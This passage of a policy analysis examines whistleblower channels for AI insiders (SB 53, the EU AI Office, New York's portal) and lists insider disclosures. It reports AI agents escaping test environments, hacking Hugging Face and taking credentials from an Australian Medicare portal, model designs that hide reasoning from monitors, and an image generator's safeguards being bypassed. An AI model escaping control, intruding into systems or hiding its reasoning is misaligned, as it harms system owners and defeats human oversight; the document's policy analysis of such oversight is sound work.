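SB 53 also protects telling "a federal authority" about a danger, but it does not define that term. LawAI notes that the term may exclude members of Congress, so an evaluator who writes to a senator about a danger that breaks no law takes a legal risk. The AIWPA would protect reports to members and committees of Congress, as well as to regulators and law enforcement.

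Many federal agencies could act on part of a problem. The SEC can investigate a false statement to investors, for example, and the Justice Department can prosecute a crime. But LawAI says no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. An insider therefore has to work out which agency to tell, and an agency that receives a report outside its remit may simply close it.

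Congress is less constrained by subject. A committee can hold hearings and subpoena documents even when nothing illegal has happened, and Congress can change the law. It is therefore well suited to reports of dangers that break no law, but it is slow, and a committee cannot order a company to withdraw a model. Confidentiality also depends heavily on which office receives the report, because the Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they reveal in a speech to Congress.

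### The EU AI Office

In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to certain AI providers can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use the channel.

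The Commission promises that its whistleblower tool offers encryption and "the highest level" of confidentiality, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). This is the Commission's own description, and encryption cannot hide who wrote a report if only a few people know the facts in it. Anonymity was especially important in the tool's first eight months, before the EU Whistleblower Directive covered reports about the AI Act.

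People without a professional connection to a provider must use a separate form that requires a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. The AI Office can therefore handle anonymous reports from insiders separately from outsiders' complaints.

The AI Office also has more power than the American recipients. It employs technical specialists, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and can evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also comes closest of these recipients to having power over dangers that break no specific rule, because it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it.

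Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they have no expert body to report to at home. The AI Office could act on such a report if the model is also sold in the EU. But SB 53 does not protect insiders who tell European officials about a danger. An evaluator fired in San Francisco would also find it hard to enforce European rights against an American employer, so anonymity would be the main protection.

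### New York's appeal to AI workers

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report dangerous and illegal conduct through her office's whistleblower portal. Any worker with relevant inside knowledge could respond, and James did not name a company or an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026).

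The New York Attorney General's office had already opened the portal in October 2019 for whistleblowers in every industry, according to Maimin and McGee (2019), *New York Attorney General’s Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*. FindKnowDo's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* explains that a whistleblower installs Tor, a browser that hides a user's location, uploads a complaint and any files, and uses a unique code to communicate with the office afterwards. Advertising such a channel is worthwhile, because insiders can't use one they have never heard of. Beri and Baker suggest that low awareness may be why the whistleblower programmes of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission started slowly.

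The appeal invites reports about danger, but the office's powers mostly concern violations of law. Mondaq lists the RAISE Act, the state's transparency law for large AI developers, along with a state data-security law, the federal law against computer hacking and the office's broad civil authority. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, but the office can already use its authority over fraud and deceptive business practices. It might therefore be able to act on the cyberattack example, in which the company misstated its test results. Acting would be harder if the company had released the same model and said nothing.

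Two months after the appeal, James created a unit to enforce AI laws. The unit will also give technical help to investigators across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). In late November, the office was still looking for attorneys to staff the unit, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

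The state has other new sources of expertise. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new office that will oversee large developers and a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced models. More than 80 scientists will contribute to the centre, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. An insider could tell officials about tests on an unreleased model, which the centre cannot examine. If the Attorney General's office asks, the centre might be able to check an insider's claim about a released model.

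New York's channel is riskier for insiders in California. Section 1102.5 should protect them if they report a violation of law. But if an evaluator in San Francisco responds to James's appeal by reporting a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 would probably not protect them, because it doesn't cover reports to other states' officials.

The table compares the external recipients. The last column is a judgement about their legal powers, since none of these powers has yet been seriously tested on a frontier model.

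| Recipient | Confidentiality | AI expertise | Power over a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Hotline keeps identity confidential at first; reports exempt from public-records law | Hiring an AI expert | No clear power |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports from companies exempt from public-records law | Still needs to build it | No clear power |
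| Federal agencies | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Usually none |
| Congress | Depends on the member or committee | Limited | Hearings, subpoenas and new laws |
| EU AI Office | Anonymous, with a secure inbox | Specialist staff | Can require action on a serious systemic risk |
| New York's Attorney General | Anonymous, with a code for replies | New unit, still hiring | No clear power |

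### One office or several

Beri and Baker propose a single whistleblower office for the whole AI industry. It could employ enough specialists to understand the reports and would be easier to find than the right department at one of a dozen agencies. It could also notice when employees of different companies describe the same problem.

If only one specialist office takes reports, an insider has nowhere else to go when it ignores one. Suppose that office has a 60% chance of acting on a serious report, and two general agencies each have a 35% chance. If the agencies decide independently, an insider who reports to both has a 58% chance that at least one will act, close to the specialist office's 60%. But the insider has to report twice, which creates more opportunities for a leak. Both agencies may also fail for the same reason, such as having no one who understands AI.

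A government can get most of both benefits by creating one specialist office while protecting reports made to any official. An agency that can't assess a report would remove the insider's name and pass it to the specialists. California could come close to this by letting insiders report dangers to either of its offices and requiring the two to share reports.

### Whether the company must hear first

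SB 53, section 1102.5 and the EU Whistleblower Directive let employees choose whether to report to their employer or to the authorities. But New York's whistleblower law normally protects a report to a public body only if the employee has first made a good-faith effort to tell the employer and given it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. Exceptions include cases where the employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or that a supervisor would destroy evidence.

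So an evaluator in New York who reports directly through the Attorney General's portal may lose protection from retaliation unless an exception applies. Anonymity reduces the need for that protection, but an anonymous evaluator can still be identified, as the example of the five evaluators shows.

Employers have good reasons to want to hear first, because they can repair a fault faster than an agency can investigate it and may know that the employee has misread a test. Most insiders seem willing to tell their employer first. In data from the SEC's programme, about three-quarters of the people who received awards had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation.

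A duty to report internally first matters most to people who would otherwise have gone to the authorities, and many of them have reason to distrust their managers. The duty makes them reveal their concern to the people who could retaliate, and gives those people time to alter records or restrict access to them. A company can get early reports by running a channel that employees trust. Ganz and Koch say research shows that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously, which makes sense if managers would rather hear bad news from their own staff than from an investigator.

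### Deadlines for a reply

The EU Directive requires recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend that American laws set deadlines too. SB 53 requires companies to send the whistleblower monthly updates but sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond, so an evaluator in California can get more regular replies from the company they are accusing than from the state.

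A deadline gives insiders a reason to expect an answer and lets them know when to try somebody else. In Europe, insiders may also be able to go public if their report leads to no appropriate action in time. The Directive's deadlines are for the authorities that each member state designates, though, and it is less clear that they bind the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

A company may release a model before an agency has to reply to a report about it. If an evaluator reports the cyberattack results four weeks before the planned release, the agency could acknowledge the report within a week, reply after three months and meet both deadlines, although the model would have been on sale for two months by then. An office for AI reports should therefore ask when the company plans to release the model, and deal first with reports that will soon be too late to act on.

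A deadline for feedback doesn't guarantee a good investigation. An overworked agency can meet the deadline by closing difficult reports or replying that it is still investigating. Ganz and Koch propose that agencies publish anonymised figures on the reports they receive, the outcomes and the time taken. These figures would make empty replies easier to spot, and an agency with a good record could use them to reassure insiders who doubt that anyone will act.

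### Sorting reports and protecting secrets

The SEC receives tens of thousands of tips a year, and Beri and Baker cite estimates that only 30–50 people sort them. An AI office would receive far fewer, but each might take longer to assess. If it received 500 reports a year, spent ten hours on the first assessment of each, and then spent 400 hours investigating each of the 25 most serious, it would need 15,000 hours of work, or about nine full-time staff. Paying them what a typical Anthropic engineer earns would cost about $5 million a year. A large state could afford this, but government pay scales may not allow such salaries.

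The office could save money by having generalists reject reports unrelated to AI safety and borrowing specialists to review the rest. Those specialists should not work for the company in the report or a competitor, which is hard to ensure in a small industry.

Staff also need to store reports securely. A whistleblower's report may contain trade secrets or prompts that get dangerous advice out of a model, so a badly protected office would attract hackers. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect reports on the internal use of models from unauthorised access and to share them only with staff who have a specific need to know. It has no similar rule for the whistleblower reports that the Attorney General receives, even though these could include an evaluator's full test report, which could be more sensitive than a company's summary.

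An office can reduce this risk by asking for less detail at first. The evaluator could say that a named model failed a cyberattack test on a certain date, and leave out the prompts. If the report looks serious, a specialist could then read the full results on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. A short first report would also protect an insider who isn't sure whether the law allows them to hand over the complete file.

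### Advice before reporting

An evaluator may want to know whether a result is dangerous before risking a career over it, but asking colleagues would reveal the concern. AIWI offers a service called Third Opinion for people in this position. Ganz and Koch describe it as a secure platform where insiders can anonymously question jointly selected independent experts without revealing confidential information.

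Suppose an evaluator is worried because a model completed 8 of 10 steps in a simulated attack on a power grid. The evaluator could use such a service to ask what kinds of test result would show that a model can do serious damage outside a laboratory. An expert might reply that the simulation matters only if it included the defences that real grids use. The evaluator could then drop a mistaken concern, or check the defences and write a much stronger report, and either would save officials time.

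The ban on confidential information is also the service's main limitation. An expert who can't see the test has to answer a general question, though the right answer may depend on the details. An insider who reveals too much could lose legal protection, because AIWI is a private organisation. The expert may also recognise the project from the question, because few companies run such tests.

Beri and Baker propose putting an advice body inside a government whistleblower office, which would avoid some of these problems. Its staff could see confidential material if the law treated a request for advice as a protected disclosure. But some insiders who hadn't yet decided whether to report would hesitate to show an official their evidence, in case the official felt obliged to act. The advice body would need a rule against passing anything to investigators without the insider's consent, perhaps with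 an exception for an imminent threat to life.

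## What AI insiders have disclosed so far, beside other sources of information

AI insiders have revealed a good deal about their companies, mostly without clear legal protection. The table lists the main safety disclosures from 2024 to December 2026. Its entries on legal protection are judgements about what the law probably covered at the time.

| Insider | What they revealed | To whom | Legal protection | What happened to them | What changed |
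|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones, Microsoft (to March 2024) | An image generator made violent and sexual pictures, and Microsoft knew | Microsoft, OpenAI, Congress, the Federal Trade Commission | None clear | Still employed in March 2024 | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI (to June 2024) | OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies | Board members, later a podcast | Only if he suspected lawbreaking | Dismissed in April 2024, for a leak according to OpenAI | Nothing known |
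| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI (April–June 2024) | The exit agreements; a model test without safety approval | The press and public | None | Risked his equity but kept it | OpenAI changed its agreements |
| Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers (June–July 2024) | Contracts that restricted reports to regulators | The SEC | Securities whistleblower law | Unknown | Senators questioned OpenAI |
| Unnamed OpenAI staff (July 2024) | OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week | Washington Post | None | Unknown | Nothing known |
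| William Saunders, OpenAI (September 2024) | Hundreds of staff could have stolen OpenAI's best models | A Senate subcommittee | None clear | Had already left; now at Anthropic | No new law |
| Unnamed source, Meta (August 2025) | Internal rules let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children | Reuters | None | Unknown | Meta deleted the rules |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic (September 2026) | A warning that AI could kill everyone | The public | None | Resigned before his equity vested | Executives endorsed a slower pace |
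| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI (to October 2026) | A warning that new designs could make AI harder to monitor | Colleagues, a board member, later the public | Possibly SB 53, for internal reports | OpenAI fired them for mishandling information, which they dispute | Nothing clear yet |
| Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind (October 2026) | Warnings about loss of control | New York City Council | None clear | Had already left | The council is considering bills |

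Only the complaint to the SEC used a whistleblower law written for that kind of report. The table is also skewed, because it includes only disclosures that became public. If an insider reported a problem to an agency in confidence and the agency fixed it without publicity, the law would have worked as its supporters hope, but the table would omit the case.

### New facts and warnings

The first seven rows each contain at least one fact that outsiders didn't have. The three from 2026 are mainly warnings.

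Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tested the company's image generator in his spare time. In December 2023 he concluded that he could get past its safeguards and told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. He posted an open letter, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, and within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had complained about. Both companies denied that his original technique had got past their safety systems. Anyone with an account could have repeated his tests, but only an insider could add that Microsoft had heard about the problem three months earlier.

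Daniel Kokotajlo's disclosure is a better example of an insider contradicting a company. In June 2024, when he and others published the "Right to Warn" letter, he told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the story appeared.

William Saunders spoke at a Senate hearing on 17 September 2024 (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). In his written testimony, he said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of colleagues steal its most advanced models. This supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about security, although the two men had worked on the same team and may have been describing the same weaknesses.

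Aschenbrenner's own case is harder to assess because he and OpenAI disagree about why he was dismissed. In a podcast interview in June 2024, he said that after a serious security incident he had sent board members a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign spies. The company gave him a formal warning. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI later told him that the memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI said the concerns he raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

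Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed in 2026, had written a proposal that companies should not build AI designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He told the Wall Street Journal that, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. Korbak, who was also dismissed, worked with Greenblatt and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an investigation that OpenAI had approved. The Journal's story, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that OpenAI's security staff inspected the researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing her, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked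 the company to remove her access almost a year earlier.

OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Neither outsiders nor the researchers' colleagues can tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it accuses them of mishandling. Korbak says that some of the colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns. That would be a harmful effect of the dismissals even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

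Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had less to lose than most of his colleagues. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to win would lead companies to do later. This is an informed opinion, but it gives officials no test result or company decision to examine.

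One reply to Coxon came closer to a disclosure. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (ETV Bharat, 2026) says that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon, so at least some insiders felt able to speak without leaving.

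On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Kokotajlo and Turner gave similar warnings by video. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to estimate the probability of the worst case, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Both sides discussed the same danger, but neither gave the council a fact it could investigate.

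Warnings still have some value as information, because a government has reason to look more closely at a technology that frightens many of the people who build it. Warnings can also change behaviour. Within days of Coxon's posts, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that development should slow down (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026), although the Hugging Face attack that summer had already put them under pressure. A hearing can attract people who know more. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes Menin inviting current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". The council is also considering a bill to pay whistleblowers part of the fines on AI companies.

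Speaking out doesn't always end a career in the AI industry. Aschenbrenner and the three researchers lost their jobs, but AIWI reports that Saunders and his fellow signatory Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, and that Neel Nanda, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name, leads a team at Google DeepMind. It may help that Saunders, Ziegler and Nanda had in-demand skills and mostly spoke about the industry's incentives.

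### Reports under SB 53

No report made under SB 53 is publicly known. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish yearly figures on reports from covered employees, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents.

Until then, the lack of public information about reports doesn't show whether the law is working. The reports are exempt from public-records law, so outsiders can't tell whether many have been filed or none. *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, March 2026) covered the complaint that legislators had weakened the law until it no longer protected AI whistleblowers effectively. That criticism of the law's text may be right, but it doesn't show how many people have used the law.

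The first figures will also need careful reading. Three reports to the Attorney General could mean that employees don't trust the law, that few developers are large enough for it to cover, or that little went wrong. Fifty reports might mostly describe things the state already knew. A count also can't show whether anyone acted on the reports. The most useful figure would be the number of reports that gave officials new information and led them to act, but the Act doesn't require the state to publish that number.

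### How governments learned about the 2026 incidents

Information about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came first from Hugging Face itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped from their test environment. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened.

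**Company reports** then supplied most of the detail. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and reviewed its earlier tests. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the Attorney General's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. None of the insiders in the table was the first to reveal any of those incidents, so a government that had relied only on whistleblowers would have known much less.

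SB 53 may not have required these admissions, because it doesn't make developers report a loss of control that hurts nobody. Illinois's new law has a similar limit, though it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of SB 53's 15 days. Companies deserve some credit for disclosing incidents they could have kept private, but they can stop doing so, and they can't report an escape they haven't noticed.

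**Outside evaluators** can check a company's account, within the limits it sets. OpenAI let METR's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The public learned a great deal from METR's report on the attack, but Korbak says he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. In a later pilot, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of what it could share. Anthropic has promised METR's staff "employee-like access", but asked its own employees not to tell them about model architectures. Korbak and his colleagues feared that these designs would make models harder to monitor, so this is one of the subjects on which an outside check would be most valuable.

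**Information requests** let a government choose what to ask. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026. The state's complaint against the company says OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the state, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Fifteen states have jointly demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A state can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and officials have to know roughly which documents exist before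 they can show that some are missing.

**Audits** will become compulsory under Illinois's law in 2028. According to the National Law Review, a large developer must then hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether it complies with the Act. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, although the developer pays for the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state. Audits are more systematic than waiting for an insider to speak up, but they happen only once a year, and an auditor who checks compliance has no particular reason to look for dangers that the Act doesn't mention.

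**Journalism** can be faster than any of these, but it often depends on insiders. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". The company's search for the source led to the three dismissals, although all three researchers deny sharing confidential information. So when a comparison credits one discovery to the press and another to whistleblowers, both may have come from insiders.

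### The Medicare portal

One incident shows roughly how much earlier a protected report could have alerted a government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reports that the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from a system run by the agency Services Australia, though OpenAI says the agent did not reach individual medical records. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

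The government therefore heard about the intrusion between 72 and 101 days after it happened. For most of that time, a whistleblower law would probably have made no difference, because employees can't report an intrusion nobody has noticed. Only better monitoring, or an alert from the Australian system itself, could have shortened that part of the delay. The exception would be if an engineer saw something odd in the logs in June and thought it too minor or too risky to mention.

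Once OpenAI knew, an insider could have told the government at most 40 days sooner, and possibly only 10. Even 10 days matter when an agent has taken credentials, because the owner won't know to change them until they learn of the theft. But OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agent had done, so an employee who reported on the first day might have wrongly told the Australians that the agent had taken patients' records.

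An insider's account would have been more valuable for its information about the company. The Australian government knows what OpenAI told it, but an employee could have revealed whether a monitoring system flagged the intrusion in June, who decided when to tell the government, and whether the logs really show that the agent never reached medical records.

American law would have given that employee, at best, an indirect way to warn Australia. Stolen files and credentials are very unlikely to meet SB 53's catastrophic-risk test. Section 1102.5 would apply if the employee reasonably believed that the intrusion broke a law. But computer-crime statutes usually require intent, and courts haven't settled whether a company intends what its agent does. Even if section 1102.5 applied, the safest recipient would have been an American authority such as California's Attorney General, who could have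 passed the warning to Australia, because it is unclear whether the section protects a report to a foreign government.

### Where the fraud figures come from

AIWI's figures for the share of fraud uncovered by whistleblowers (40%) and by internal audits (16.5%) match the 2016 edition of *Report to the Nations*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). ACFE members described 2,410 cases they had investigated. Tips had exposed 39.1% of them and internal audits 16.5%.

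Customers, suppliers and competitors send tips too, so not every tip is a whistleblower's report. Employees supplied 51.5% of the tips in the survey, which accounted for about 20% of all cases. Employee tips therefore led internal audits by about four percentage points, while tips from all sources led by more than twenty.

The ACFE repeats the survey every two years, and the pattern is stable. In the 2024 edition, tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 cases and internal audits exposed 14%. Employees supplied 52% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 22% of all cases. This strengthens the claim that employees are an important source, but their share is about half what the 40% figure suggests.

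Even the corrected figure is a poor guide to AI. The survey covers occupational fraud, in which people steal from or deceive the organisation they work for, so the employer is the victim and usually wants to hear about it. An evaluator who says that a company has hidden a dangerous test result is accusing the employer, and needs to reach someone outside. The 216 corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied are a closer comparison, because the company was often the wrongdoer. Employees exposed 17% of them.

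The survey also counts only frauds that somebody detected. If audits rarely find a certain type of fraud and employees never mention it, that type is missing from both percentages. This gap matters more for AI, because some of the worst dangers have not yet caused any harm that would reveal them. Stolen money eventually leaves a gap in the accounts, but a model's ability to help with a biological weapon may appear only in a test report. Insiders may therefore be more important for detecting AI risks than for detecting fraud, though fraud surveys can't measure how much more.

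### How insiders can check what companies report

Bommasani and colleagues treat whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public reporting as parts of one package, under the motto "trust but verify". Each helps most where another is weak. For example, a company's report can cover hundreds of tests that no single employee knows about, while an employee can disclose that the report left out a failed test.

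An insider can also make an official request more effective. Suppose an engineer tells California's Attorney General the name of a log in which OpenAI records every time an agent escapes from a test. The state can then demand that log, and if the company doesn't produce it, a judge can order the company to hand over that specific document. Without that information, officials who receive a few dozen redacted messages can only say that the reply seems incomplete, which is roughly California's position. The state has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), which suggests it sees insiders as a way around this problem.

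The possibility that an employee will report an incident can make a company more honest even if no one does. Suppose hiding an incident would save a company $300,000, and the fine for hiding it is $1 million. The company then gains on average by hiding it if the chance of exposure is below 30%. An audit with a 20% chance of finding the incident would not deter it. If there is also an independent 20% chance that an employee would report the incident, the total chance of exposure rises to 36%, and the company does better to tell the truth. A leading developer would probably save far more than $300,000 by hiding a serious incident, so the fine would have to be much larger.

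Outside reports can also help insiders recognise problems. Coxon said that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shocked him, and he resigned days after reading it. An employee who sees only one part of a project may not recognise a problem until somebody publishes the rest. This is another reason to adopt Baker and colleagues' idea of showing employees what their company tells inspectors, which could catch honest mistakes as well as lies.

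These sources can also fail together. If OpenAI's staff are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators, METR will learn less from its next visit, and the employees will lose the outsiders best able to tell them whether a worry is justified. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A legislature could go further and protect reports to any evaluator appointed by the company or the state. An employee who told METR about a missing test would then have the same protection as one who told the Attorney General, and METR would already have permission to investigate.
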